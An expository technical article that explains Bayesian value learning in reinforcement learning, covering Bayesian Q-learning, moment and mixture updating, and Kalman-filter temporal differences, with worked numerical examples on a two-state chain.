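# Bayesian value learning with Kalman-filter updates: Bayesian Q-learning, Gaussian process temporal differences and what each assumes about the value function

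## Value functions, uncertainty and the Kalman filter

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Many of its algorithms estimate values, which are how much reward the agent can expect in the long run from a given situation, or from a given action in that situation. A conventional algorithm stores each estimate as a single number. Bayesian value learning keeps a probability distribution over the possible numbers and revises it as rewards arrive. The distribution is typically wider after two observations than after two thousand, because the estimate is less certain.

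The methods differ in what their probability distributions cover. *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) gives each action in each state a separate distribution over its value. *Reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes* (Engel, Mannor and Meir, 2005) puts a distribution over the value function as a whole, a method called Gaussian process temporal differences (GPTD). *Kalman Temporal Differences* (Geist and Pietquin, 2010) describes the value function by adjustable parameters and tracks them with a Kalman filter, a procedure from 1960 for following a changing system through noisy measurements. Exact Bayesian inference about values is impractical in all but tiny problems, so each method makes a simplifying assumption about the values, the noise or the environment. The reliability of the resulting uncertainty estimates depends on how well that assumption fits the problem.

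### Values and the Bellman equation

The usual model of the agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a distribution of rewards for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses the running example of an online shop, where the state describes the customer and the contents of the cart, the action is the product to suggest next, and the reward is the profit at checkout. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

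An agent that follows one policy passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂. The return is the discounted sum of those rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return generally differs from run to run, because transitions and rewards can both be random. Its mean, over all the runs that could start in state s, is the value V(s). The action value Q(s,a) is the same mean when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. Action values are the more useful quantity for choosing what to do, since an agent that has them can compare the actions open to it without knowing where each one leads.

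Splitting the first reward off the return gives the Bellman equation. What remains after the first step is γ times the return from the next state, so

V(s) = r̄(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′),

where r̄(s) is the mean reward in s under the policy, P(s′|s) is the probability of the next state under the policy, and the sum runs over all next states. The best possible policy has its own version, the Bellman optimality equation. With Q∗ for the action values of that policy,

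Q∗(s,a) = r̄(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q∗(s′,b),

where the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. The equation for a fixed policy is linear in the unknown values. The optimality equation is not, because of the maximum, and that difference will decide which methods have exact formulas.

One small example illustrates all the methods that follow. It has two states, A and B, with one action in each. The action in A always leads to B with reward 0, and the action in B always ends the episode with reward 1. The discount factor is 0.9. No reward follows the end of the episode, so V(B) = 1 and V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

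### Learning from temporal differences

Given the transition probabilities and mean rewards, finding the values is a matter of solving simultaneous equations. A learning agent usually has neither, only a stream of transitions. Temporal-difference (TD) learning replaces the average over next states with the one next state that actually occurred, and the true values with current estimates V̂. The mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation is then the TD error,

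δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s),

and the agent moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards closing it: V̂(s) becomes V̂(s) + αδ, where α is the learning rate. The quantity r + γV̂(s′) is a bootstrapped target, meaning a training target that contains the learner's own estimate of the next state's value.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, applies the same idea to the optimality equation. After action a in state s yields reward r and next state s′, the new estimate is

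Q̂(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q̂(s′,b) − Q̂(s,a)].

The maximum is the highest estimated value of any action in s′, whichever action the agent takes next. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning that it learns the value of one policy from data that another policy gathered. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the estimates converge to Q∗ with probability 1 under certain conditions. Rewards must be bounded, the agent must store a separate table entry for each state and action, and it must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must sum to infinity while their squares sum to a finite number, as they do when the rate is proportional to one over the number of visits. The guarantee does not hold without the table, and Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may then fail to converge correctly.

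On the two-state chain, the two update rules coincide because there is only one action. Suppose both estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5. On the first pass, the TD error at A is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so A's estimate stays at 0, while B's moves halfway to its reward, to 0.5. On the second pass, A's estimate moves to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 and B's to 0.75. The true value of A is 0.9, but the estimate of 0.225 includes no indication that it comes from only two passes and is still far off.

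Geist and Pietquin write these algorithms in one form, in which the new parameters equal the old parameters plus a gain times the TD error. In tabular Q-learning, the gain is a vector with α in the entry for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. They then look for the best gain, which means deriving the learning rate instead of treating it as a nuisance setting.

### What a distribution adds

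The convergence theorem requires the agent to keep trying everything forever, which is little help to an agent that must earn reward while it learns. Dearden and colleagues explain that an agent with too little incentive to explore may settle on a poor policy because it looks better than the unknown, while one that explores too freely keeps testing options it already has good reason to reject. The ideal solution would plan over every state of knowledge the agent could reach, but exact solutions exist only for very restricted cases, mostly bandits, which are problems with a single state, several actions and unknown payoffs.

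Common practical rules for choosing actions use only the estimated values. Boltzmann exploration, for instance, picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q̂/T), where the temperature T controls how random the choice is. If two actions have estimated values 5 and 4, then with T = 1 the rule chooses the second action 27% of the time, however uncertain the estimates are. Suppose the beliefs about the two values are normal and independent. If both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that the second action is better is practically nil, and there is little reason to try it. If the second instead has a standard deviation of 3, that chance is about 37%, so there is much more reason to try it even though the estimates are the same.

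Uncertainty also affects how fast to learn, because a new observation should change an uncertain estimate a lot and a well-supported one very little. A learner that tracks the variance of its estimates can calculate the right step size for each update, whereas Q-learning follows a preset schedule. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that the prior, or starting distribution, also steadies learning by keeping a few early data points from pulling the estimates far from the truth.

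The uncertainty discussed here is about the value, and it is easily confused with randomness in the return. Consider a state with one action, which ends the episode and pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. The value is 5. The return has a standard deviation of 5 no matter how often the agent visits the state, and this randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty. An agent that does not know the odds is also uncertain about the value, and this epistemic uncertainty shrinks with experience. If the agent estimates the value by averaging the returns, its estimate has a standard error of 0.5 after 100 visits and 0.05 after 10,000. An agent that explored wherever returns vary most would keep revisiting this state long after it had little left to learn there.

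Engel and colleagues make the separation exact by writing the return as D(s) = V(s) + ΔV(s), where V(s) is the mean and ΔV(s) is a residual with mean zero. They call uncertainty about V extrinsic and the randomness of ΔV intrinsic. An agent that knows the MDP completely has no uncertainty about V, so all the remaining variation is in ΔV. If the MDP is deterministic but unknown to the agent, ΔV is zero and all the uncertainty is about V. The two-state chain is deterministic and unknown, so any variance computed for it is either epistemic or an artefact of the method.

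### Rewards are not readings of values

Bayesian inference combines a prior p(x), which is a distribution over the unknown quantity x, with a likelihood p(y|x), which is the probability of observing y if x were the truth. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the result sums to 1 gives the posterior, the updated belief about x. In a bandit problem the likelihood is obvious, because each payoff is a noisy reading of the mean that the agent is trying to learn.

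In an MDP, the agent observes immediate rewards, but an action's value also depends on the rewards that follow. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, explain that actions influence later states, so an action with a low immediate reward may still be the best one, and a model of immediate rewards is not enough to identify it. In the two-state chain, the reward at A is always 0 but the value is 0.9. Dearden and colleagues had already identified this mismatch in 1998. Their beliefs were about expected total rewards, but their data were "instances of actual, local rewards", so the standard updating formulas did not apply. Ho, Singh and Guo (2026), in *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem*, still start from the fact that the agent never observes Q∗ directly. A Bayesian method therefore needs a likelihood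 that connects rewards to values, and much of the disagreement between methods is about which likelihood to use.

The most literal choice of observation is the complete return from an episode, which is a noisy measurement of the value of the policy that produced it. However, the filter cannot update until the episode ends, and Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021), in *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, judge direct samples of the true action values impractical in most settings.

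Many methods treat the bootstrapped target r + γV̂(s′) as if it were the noisy reading. They can then use ordinary Bayesian regression, but the substitution is hard to defend as inference. On the first pass through the chain, the target for A is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. The regression treats this as evidence that V(A) is near 0, although the figure comes entirely from an arbitrary starting guess about B. Fellows and colleagues object that such a target is no longer a noisy estimate of any true value and that existing methods ignore its dependence on V̂. On their analysis, the calculation yields a posterior over Bellman operators, which map a value function to the right-hand side of its Bellman equation. Ho and colleagues add that the posterior leaves out the randomness of V̂ itself, and that the target does not follow the Gaussian distribution these methods assume.

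A more principled likelihood keeps both values unknown. Rearranging the Bellman equation for an observed transition gives

r = V(s) − γV(s′) + noise,

so the reward becomes a noisy reading of a difference between two hidden values. In the chain, the reward of 0 at A is then evidence that V(A) is close to 0.9 × V(B). On its own it says nothing of how large either of them is; the reward at B has to settle that. GPTD and KTD both start here. The weak point has moved into the noise term, which must now absorb the gap between the next state that happened to occur and the average over all those that might have. With deterministic transitions there is no such gap. Ho and colleagues avoid it differently, by building the likelihood from the optimality equation with the average over next states left in, and they have to assume that the agent can compute or approximate that average. That is a real concession,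 since the appeal of Q-learning is that it needs no knowledge of the transition probabilities.

### Gaussian conditioning and the Kalman filter

The rearranged Bellman equation has a practical merit as well: it is linear in the unknown values. For a linear measurement with Gaussian beliefs and Gaussian noise, the posterior has an exact formula and is again Gaussian, so the same formula applies to the next observation. (Bayesian Q-learning relies on a different self-reproducing family, the normal-gamma distribution.)

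Let x be a hidden vector, for example the values of all the states in a list. The current belief about x has a mean vector m and a covariance matrix P. The diagonal entries of P are the variances of the individual components, and the off-diagonal entries measure how far the errors in two components go together. The agent observes a single number

y = hᵀx + n.

Here h is a known vector of coefficients, hᵀx is the sum of the products of matching entries of h and x, and n is noise with mean 0 and variance σ², independent of x. For a transition from s to s′ with reward r, y is r, and h has 1 in the position of s, −γ in the position of s′ and 0 elsewhere.

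Gaussian conditioning is the rule for revising one Gaussian quantity on learning another. The mean of x shifts by the surprise in y, times the covariance of x with y, divided by the variance of y. For the linear measurement above, the covariance of x with y is Ph and the variance of y is hᵀPh + σ². The Kalman filter carries out the revision in these steps:

- Prediction: ŷ = hᵀm, the measurement that the current belief implies.
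- Innovation: e = y − ŷ, the prediction error.
- Innovation variance: S = hᵀPh + σ², the part of the expected error due to uncertainty about x plus the part due to noise.
- Kalman gain: K = Ph/S, a vector with one entry for each component of x.
- New mean: m⁺ = m + Ke.
- New covariance: P⁺ = P − KSKᵀ.

With a reward as the measurement, the innovation is r − V̂(s) + γV̂(s′), which is the TD error. The Kalman update is therefore a TD update with a calculated gain, which Geist and Pietquin describe as a set of adaptive learning rates. Tabular Q-learning changes only the estimate for the visited state-action pair, whereas the Kalman update also changes the estimates for states outside the transition if their values are correlated with the values of states in it. These correlations can come from earlier updates or from the prior. GPTD sets them in advance with a kernel, a function that specifies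 how strongly the values of any two states should be correlated.

The hidden vector x may also change over time, as values do whenever the agent improves its policy. The simplest model is a random walk, which adds a random vector with mean 0 and covariance W to x before each measurement. The mean then stays the same and P grows to P + W before the steps above. Geist and Pietquin acknowledge that they use the random walk as a heuristic, because the true evolution of the values is hard to model. They leave W and σ² for the practitioner to choose.

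Suppose the belief about a single hidden number has mean 0 and variance 1, h is 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. The agent predicts 0 and observes y = 2, so the innovation is 2. The innovation variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the gain is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The new mean is 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the new variance is 1 − 0.8² × 1.25 = 0.2. For a second observation, the gain would be only 0.2/0.45, or about 0.44, because the estimate is now less uncertain. If the hidden number drifts with variance 0.3 between the observations, its variance rises to 0.5 before the second one, and the gain rises to 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. Continued drift keeps the gain from shrinking toward zero, so the filter keeps learning.

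The formula for the new variance contains no y. An observation of 20 instead of 2 would have moved the mean to 16 but left the variance at 0.2. The variance of a linear Kalman filter depends on which measurements the agent has taken and on the noise levels its designer specified. If those levels are wrong, surprising data will not correct the reported uncertainty.

Geist and Pietquin also warn against mistaking Kalman filtering for Bayesian filtering. A Bayesian filter computes the complete posterior distribution of the hidden vector, whereas a Kalman filter computes only a mean and a covariance, using corrections proportional to the innovation. The two coincide when the model is linear and Gaussian, because a mean and a covariance then determine the whole distribution. When the model is linear but the noise is not Gaussian, as with the payoff of 0 or 10, the Kalman filter still gives the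 best linear estimate, provided that the variances are right and the noise is white, meaning uncorrelated from one step to the next. However, the mean and covariance may not fully describe the posterior. The maximum in the optimality equation makes the model nonlinear, so even the mean and covariance generally have to be approximated.

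## Bayesian Q-learning: a separate belief for each state and action

Like ordinary Q-learning, Bayesian Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state, but each entry holds a belief instead of a single number. Dearden and colleagues define this as a belief about the unknown distribution of the return D(s,a), the discounted sum of rewards that follows when the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The mean of that distribution is the optimal action value Q∗(s,a). Four assumptions let the agent represent each belief with four numbers.

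### Normal returns and independent priors

The method assumes that every D(s,a) has a normal distribution. Each entry therefore has only two unknowns, the mean μ, which is the action value itself, and the precision τ, which is one divided by the variance. Dearden and colleagues defend this assumption with the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many random terms tends towards a normal distribution. They argue that the return, as a sum of random rewards, is approximately normal if the discount factor is close to 1 and the MDP is ergodic under the optimal policy. Ergodic means roughly that the agent keeps coming back to the same states, so its starting point stops mattering in the long run. *ε-BMC* (2020), a method for adjusting how often an agent acts at random, uses the same argument.

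Many tasks don't meet those conditions. Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) point out in *Priors Matter* that typical test problems are not ergodic and often consist of separate episodes. Many tasks also give no reward at most steps, and successive rewards are independent only given the state. If an action ends the episode with a reward of either 0 or 10, its return has two possible values and isn't normal at any discount factor. The same researchers trained Q-learning networks on 19 environments until they converged, then tested the remaining TD errors for normality. The test rejected normality in every environment, even with the mean and variance fitted to the data. That result is evidence mainly against methods that assume normal TD errors, because the 1998 assumption is about returns. The points about episodes and sparse rewards apply to both assumptions.

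The prior beliefs about different entries are also independent. Dearden and colleagues call this "fairly innocuous", because it limits only what the agent can know in advance. For example, a designer cannot tell the agent that neighbouring positions in a maze probably have similar values. This defence is sound for the prior, since starting with independent beliefs does not stop an agent from learning how values are linked. Ho and colleagues also start from independent normal priors over a table of action values, yet obtain a posterior in which the values are correlated.

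### The normal-gamma belief

The prior for each entry belongs to the normal-gamma family, a joint distribution over μ and τ with the density

p(μ,τ) ∝ τ^(1/2) exp(−λτ(μ − μ₀)²/2) × τ^(α−1) exp(−βτ).

The reason for choosing it is convenience: a normal-gamma prior combined with independent samples of a normal variable gives a normal-gamma posterior. The agent can therefore store the belief as four numbers, called hyperparameters. (From here on α is one of them, and not the learning rate.)

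- μ₀ is the current estimate of the action value.
- λ measures how many observations that estimate is worth.
- α and β describe the precision, whose expected value is α/β. Each observation adds a half to α, while β accumulates squared deviations.

When α is greater than 1, the expected variance of the return is β/(α − 1), and the variance of its mean is

Var[μ] = β/(λ(α − 1)).

The first quantity is the agent's estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, and dividing it by λ gives the epistemic uncertainty. Dearden and colleagues report that the initial value of Var[μ] seemed to affect performance most, and that larger values usually worked better.

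Suppose the agent observes n independent returns whose mean is M₁ and whose mean square is M₂. The new hyperparameters are

μ₀′ = (λμ₀ + nM₁)/(λ + n)

λ′ = λ + n

α′ = α + n/2

β′ = β + n(M₂ − M₁²)/2 + nλ(M₁ − μ₀)²/(2(λ + n)).

The second term of β′ measures the spread of the returns around their mean, and the third measures how far that mean is from the prior estimate. Take a prior with μ₀ = 0, λ = 1, α = 2 and β = 1, for which Var[μ] is 1. A single return of 2 moves the estimate to 1 and β to 2, and the variance falls to 2/(2 × 1.5) = 0.67. A return of 20 would raise β to 101 and the variance to about 34. A linear Kalman filter computes the same variance in both cases, so the normal-gamma belief has the advantage that a surprising return makes the agent less certain.

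Unsurprising returns have the opposite effect, which can mislead the agent. Suppose an action ends the episode and gives a reward of 10 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise, so its value is 0.5. The first ten returns are all 0 with a probability of about 60%. In that case, with the same prior, β stays at 1 while λ rises to 11 and α to 7. The agent's posterior for the value then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.12, which puts the true value four standard deviations away. *EUBRL* (2025), which studies agents that learn a model of their environment, proves that this dependence on the sample variance can break a guarantee that the agent stays sufficiently optimistic about what it has not yet learned.

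### Forcing the beliefs to stay independent

The formulas so far would let the agent update each entry separately if it could observe independent returns. It cannot, and the values of different entries are linked. The last assumption is that beliefs about different entries remain independent anyway, at every stage of learning. Dearden and colleagues concede that this is "likely to be violated", since observations at different states can be strongly correlated and the Bellman equations relate them. They make the assumption to keep the table compact, and do not argue that the correlations are small. Vlassis, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, in a survey chapter titled *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe the step as forcing independence by breaking the correlations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such correlations as a fundamental property of MDPs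 that a good method should be able to represent.

The two-state chain shows how much information separate beliefs lose. Suppose V(A) and V(B) have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent knows that rewards and transitions are deterministic. After moving from A to B with reward 0, it knows that V(A) = 0.9 × V(B). The Kalman formulas, with no noise, reduce the variance of V(A) to 0.45 and that of V(B) to 0.55, and make the two values perfectly correlated. When the agent then receives a reward of 1 at B, the estimates become 1 for B and 0.9 for A, so it learns both values in one pass. With separate beliefs, the reward at B changes only the entry for B, and the estimate for A doesn't change until the next pass.

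Ez-zizi, Farrell and Leslie (2015), in *Bayesian reinforcement learning in Markovian and non-Markovian tasks*, keep the correlations by running a Kalman filter over the whole table. A single reward typically moves the values at the two ends of the transition in opposite directions, and it moves any other value correlated with the difference between them. This takes far more storage. For a maze with 264 states and four actions, one of the 1998 test problems, Bayesian Q-learning stores 4,224 numbers, while a covariance matrix over the table's 1,056 entries has 558,096 distinct elements.

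Keeping the correlations exactly is harder still when the agent is learning optimal values. The posterior that Ho and colleagues derive is a mixture of truncated normal distributions, with one component for each way of choosing the best action in all the relevant next states. Ten next states with four actions each give 4¹⁰ components, or about a million. *Model Based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) instead represents uncertainty about the model of the environment and derives the distributions over action values from that. Each model implies a complete set of values that satisfies the Bellman equations, so the method does not have to store the correlations between values separately.

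Bayesian Q-learning also requires finite sets of states and actions, because it stores a separate entry for every pair. It therefore cannot be applied directly to a robot whose position is continuous. It also does not generalise between similar states. After a thousand visits to one state, the agent has learned nothing about a similar state next to it unless a transition connects the two. Even then, each update carries information back only one step, from a state to the one before it.

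### Moment updating

After each step the agent has one reward r and one next state s′. The missing part of the return is D(s′), the return from s′ onwards. Dearden and colleagues assume that the agent will take the action that currently has the highest mean in s′, and use the belief stored for that action as the distribution of D(s′). They propose two ways of doing so. The simpler one, moment updating, works like this:

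1. From the hyperparameters of the best action in s′, compute the mean of the return, E[D(s′)] = μ₀, and its mean square, E[D(s′)²] = μ₀² + (1 + 1/λ)β/(α − 1).
2. Imagine drawing infinitely many returns from this distribution and turning each into r + γD(s′). Their mean is M₁ = r + γE[D(s′)], and their mean square is M₂ = r² + 2rγE[D(s′)] + γ²E[D(s′)²].
3. Apply the normal-gamma formulas to the entry for (s,a) with these two moments and n = 1, so that all the imaginary returns together count as one observation.

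On the two-state chain, let both entries start with μ₀ = 0, λ = 1, α = 2 and β = 1. On the first pass, E[D(B)] is 0 and E[D(B)²] is 2, so the target for A has M₁ = 0 and M₂ = 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. The mean of A stays at 0, and its variance falls to 1.81/(2 × 1.5) = 0.60. B ends the episode, so its reward of 1 is an actual return, and its mean rises to 0.5. After a second pass, A has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.63, and B has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47. Unlike the single numbers of Q-learning, these beliefs show that two passes are too few.

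The means follow ordinary Q-learning with a particular learning-rate schedule. With n = 1, the update adds (M₁ − μ₀)/(λ + 1) to μ₀, which is the TD error multiplied by a learning rate that falls as visits accumulate. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025) derives nearly the same rule from a normal belief for each entry. If the belief before the nth update has variance σ²/(n − 1) and the target has variance σ², Bayes' rule gives a learning rate of 1/n. In both derivations, the rate depends only on the number of visits, not on how often the agent has seen the next state. The schedule is also slow, because the average still includes the uninformative early targets. After 100 passes through the chain, the mean of A is only 0.84.

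Moment updating has a worse problem with the variance. Suppose the agent learns from a log that contains many transitions from a state s to a state t, all with reward 0, and none that start in t. Each state has one action, the discount factor is 0.9, and both entries start with the same prior as before. Nothing in the log reveals anything about how good t is. The belief about t never changes, so every update of s uses M₁ = 0 and M₂ = 1.62. Each one adds 1 to λ, a half to α and 0.81 to β. After n updates,

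Var[μ] = (1 + 0.81n)/((1 + n)(1 + n/2)).

This variance is 0.60 after one update, 0.14 after ten and 82/(101 × 51), or about 0.016, after a hundred, and it keeps falling towards zero roughly as 1.62/n. Yet the value of s is 0.9 times the value of t, and the variance of t is still 1, so the variance of s should be at least 0.81. The exact joint calculation for the chain, which also used the prior for A as evidence about B, still left a variance of 0.45, and seeing the same transition again would not have lowered it. After 100 updates, the agent's standard deviation for s is 0.13, although its belief about t implies 0.9. If t turned out to be worth 2, the value of s would be 1.8, more than 14 of the agent's standard deviations from its estimate.

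Moment updating counts the lost uncertainty about the mean as randomness in the return. The mean square of D(t) is 2, of which 1 comes from the expected randomness of the return and 1 from doubt about its mean. It puts both into β, so the agent treats returns from s as highly variable, with a variance approaching 1.62, and their mean as known very precisely. Dearden and colleagues recognised that the precision of the mean rises too fast, so the agent explores too little and can settle early on a poor strategy. Guo and colleagues object more broadly to methods of this kind, including the 1998 one, because the likelihood is built from the current estimates and changes whenever they do, so the meaning of the posterior keeps shifting.

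The 1998 paper suggests exponential forgetting as an admittedly ad hoc remedy, but omits the details for lack of space. Exponential forgetting multiplies the influence of earlier examples by a constant slightly below 1 at each update. In a simple version, which multiplies λ, α and β by 0.99 before each update, λ levels off at 100. The variance of s in the example then stops falling at about 0.017. This is better than falling to zero, but still far below 0.81. The limit also depends on the forgetting factor, not on how much the agent knows about t. Holding the variance at 0.81 would take a λ of about 4, and the estimate would then depend on only a handful of recent transitions. Forgetting does help with stale targets, since it gradually removes them from the average.

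### Mixture updating

The alternative treats the missing return as unknown instead of summarising it by two moments. Mixture updating first asks what the agent would believe if it knew D(s′), and then averages over the possibilities:

1. For each possible value x of D(s′), apply the normal-gamma formulas to the entry for (s,a) as though the agent had observed the return r + γx.
2. Weight each resulting posterior by the probability of x under the current belief about s′, and add them up. This gives p_mix(μ,τ) = ∫ p(μ,τ | r + γx) p(D(s′) = x) dx.
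3. Replace the mixture with the normal-gamma distribution closest to it.

The replacement is necessary because a weighted sum of normal-gamma distributions is generally not normal-gamma, and without it the belief would become more complicated at every step. (Statisticians call this strategy assumed density filtering.) "Closest" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p_mix/p) when μ and τ follow the mixture, with p as the candidate replacement. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Writing E for averages under the mixture, Dearden and colleagues show that the minimum satisfies

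μ₀ = E[τμ]/E[τ]

λ = 1/(E[τμ²] − μ₀²E[τ])

log α − ψ(α) = log E[τ] − E[log τ]

β = α/E[τ].

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The equation for α has no closed-form solution, but its left side decreases steadily as α grows, so a numerical search can solve it. The method keeps α slightly above 1, since Var[μ] is otherwise infinite. The four averages E[τ], E[τμ], E[τμ²] and E[log τ] need numerical integration, but only over x, because each has a simple formula when x is fixed. For example, the expected precision for a fixed x is α′/β′.

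In the example with the unexplored state t, one mixture update changes the hyperparameters of s from λ = 1, α = 2, β = 1 to about λ = 1.06, α = 2.08, β = 1.01. The variance falls from 1 to 0.88, whereas moment updating would reduce it to 0.60. The count λ barely changes because the agent has learned very little. With a discount factor of 1, λ would not change at all. The beliefs about s and t would then predict the same returns, and averaging a posterior over the returns that the prior predicts gives back the prior. The agent would therefore never become more certain about s than about t, however often it repeated the transition.

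Mixture updating can also be too cautious, because it averages over all the randomness in D(t), some of which may remain even when the agent knows V(t). In a simplified case, the discount factor is 1, the reward is 0, returns are normal with a known variance of 1, and s always leads to a state t whose value the agent knows exactly. One transition should then settle the value of s, but a mixture update only reduces the variance of the agent's belief about that value from v to v(1 + 2v)/(1 + v)². Reducing the variance from 1 to 0.1 takes 67 mixture updates but only nine moment updates. Moment updating is therefore more reasonable when the agent knows the value of the next state well, and mixture updating when it does not.

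Another rule for separate beliefs passes on the uncertainty about the next value without adding the randomness of the return. *Wasserstein Actor-Critic* (2023) adopts it from earlier work by Metelli, Likmeta and Restelli. The new belief about (s,a) is the distribution that minimises a weighted sum of two squared Wasserstein distances, one to the old belief and the other to r plus γ times the belief about the next action value. A Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For normal beliefs, the rule takes weighted averages of the means and of the standard deviations. In the example, the standard deviation of s would settle at 0.9 × 1, which gives the variance of 0.81 that moment updating misses. However, the weight acts as a learning rate that again has to be chosen, because it no longer follows from Bayes' rule.

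For each transition, moment updating needs a few lines of arithmetic, while mixture updating needs four integrals and a numerical search. Dearden and colleagues justify the extra computation by arguing that in most applications acting is a greater burden than computing. In their experiments, mixture updating gave the best overall performance when combined with an exploration rule based on the value of perfect information.

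### What the authors proved about convergence

Under moment updating, the means follow Q-learning with a suitable learning-rate schedule, so the convergence theorem for Q-learning applies to them. If the agent tries every action infinitely often in every state, each mean converges to the true action value. Dearden and colleagues also prove that the variance of each mean goes to zero under the same condition. An agent that selects actions from these beliefs then ends up with an optimal policy.

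Under moment updating, a small variance shows that the agent has updated an entry many times, but it is not evidence that the estimate has converged to the right value. In the log of transitions from s to t, the agent never tries the action in t, so the condition does not hold and the estimate for s may be far from the truth, yet its variance still goes to zero.

Whether the agent keeps trying every action depends on how it chooses actions. According to "Bayesian Q-learning", Q-value sampling, which picks each action with the current probability that it is the best, meets this condition. The rule based on the value of perfect information may stop trying some actions, and the paper suggests adding random noise to it to restore the guarantee.

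"Bayesian Q-learning" (1998) offers no proof for mixture updating, only a conjecture that the means converge to the true values and that similar theorems hold. The proofs also don't cover exponential forgetting with a constant factor. With a factor of 0.99, the learning rate never drops below 0.01, so the sum of its squares is infinite, whereas the Q-learning theorem requires a finite sum. The 1998 guarantees therefore apply only to plain moment updating, which the paper found to be overconfident.

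## Kalman filters over the weights of a linear value function

Bayesian Q-learning cannot generalise between similar states. The usual way to let an agent do so is to describe each state by a list of numbers, called features, and write its value as a weighted sum of them. The agent then has to learn only one weight per feature, and each weight affects the values of many states. A Kalman filter can keep a joint Gaussian belief about the weights, including the correlations that Bayesian Q-learning discards.

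### The reward as a measurement of the weights

Let φ(s) be the vector of p features for state s and θ the vector of weights, so that V(s) = φ(s)ᵀθ. The designer fixes the features in advance and the agent learns only θ. If the agent's belief about θ has mean m and covariance P, then V(s) has mean φ(s)ᵀm and variance φ(s)ᵀPφ(s), and the covariance between the values of states s and t is φ(s)ᵀPφ(t).

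Putting the weighted sums into the rearranged Bellman equation gives

r = φ(s)ᵀθ − γφ(s′)ᵀθ + n = hᵀθ + n, with h = φ(s) − γφ(s′).

The reward is therefore a noisy linear measurement of the weights θ, with h as the measurement vector. When the episode ends, φ(s′) is zero. The Kalman steps for a linear measurement apply with θ as the hidden vector, so the gain is K = Ph/S, where S = hᵀPh + σ².

Geist and Pietquin obtain the same gain without assuming Gaussian distributions. They restrict the weight corrections to be proportional to the TD error and choose the gain that minimizes the expected squared error in the weights. For an arbitrary gain K, the covariance of the remaining error is P − PhKᵀ − KhᵀP + SKKᵀ. Its trace, tr(P) − 2KᵀPh + SKᵀK, is the expected squared error. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives K = Ph/S.

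They also show what the filter computes over many steps. If the weights are constant and all distributions are Gaussian, its mean is the θ that minimises

Σ (r − hᵀθ)²/σ² + (θ − m₀)ᵀP₀⁻¹(θ − m₀),

where the sum runs over all transitions so far, and m₀ and P₀ are the prior mean and covariance. The first term penalises violations of the Bellman equation and the second penalises departures from the prior. With deterministic transitions, the noise n stands for the part of the Bellman equation that the features cannot reproduce. A designer who trusts the features should make σ² small, and with a table it can be close to zero.

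The designer has to supply σ², m₀ and P₀ before learning starts. Geist and Pietquin chose theirs by trial and error. *MM-KTD* (2020) states that the filter gives accurate estimates when such settings are known in advance, and it weighs several candidate models against each other when they are not.

### The two-state chain with and without correlations

The two-state chain needs one feature per state, so θ is the pair of values V(A) and V(B). The two values have uncorrelated priors, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ² is 0.1. The move from A to B has h = (1, −0.9), and the final step from B has h = (0, 1).

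| | Mean of A | Mean of B | Variance of A | Variance of B | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After A → B, reward 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.476 | 0.576 | 0.471 |
| After B → end, reward 1 | 0.697 | 0.852 | 0.148 | 0.085 | 0.070 |

The first reward matches the filter's prediction, so the means stay at 0, but the update creates a covariance of 0.471 between the values of A and B (a correlation of 0.90). When the reward of 1 arrives at B, the gain is 0.471/0.676 = 0.697 for A and 0.576/0.676 = 0.852 for B. Both estimates rise at once, as in the calculation without noise. The noise and the prior keep them below 0.9 and 1; after ten passes they are 0.875 and 0.982.

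If we delete the covariance after the first step and keep the two variances, the gain for A at the second step is 0, so its estimate stays at 0 while B's rises to 0.852 as before. On the second pass, the filter predicts a reward of 0 − 0.9 × 0.852 = −0.767 for the move from A to B and receives 0. It adjusts both estimates to reduce this error, which lowers B from 0.852 to 0.761, away from the true value of 1. The full filter has a much smaller error and lowers B by only 0.003. After two passes, the filter without correlations has 0.566 for A and 0.864 for B, and the full filter has 0.787 and 0.919.

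Dropping the correlations loses more in a longer chain. A full filter can carry a reward at the end back to every earlier state in one update, while a filter without correlations needs another pass for each step back. But each update of the full filter takes on the order of p² operations.

### Random-walk noise and changing policies

If the filter treats the weights as constant, new rewards eventually barely change the estimates, even when the agent has changed its policy. Geist and Pietquin therefore model the weights as a random walk and call its steps, which have covariance W, the evolution noise.

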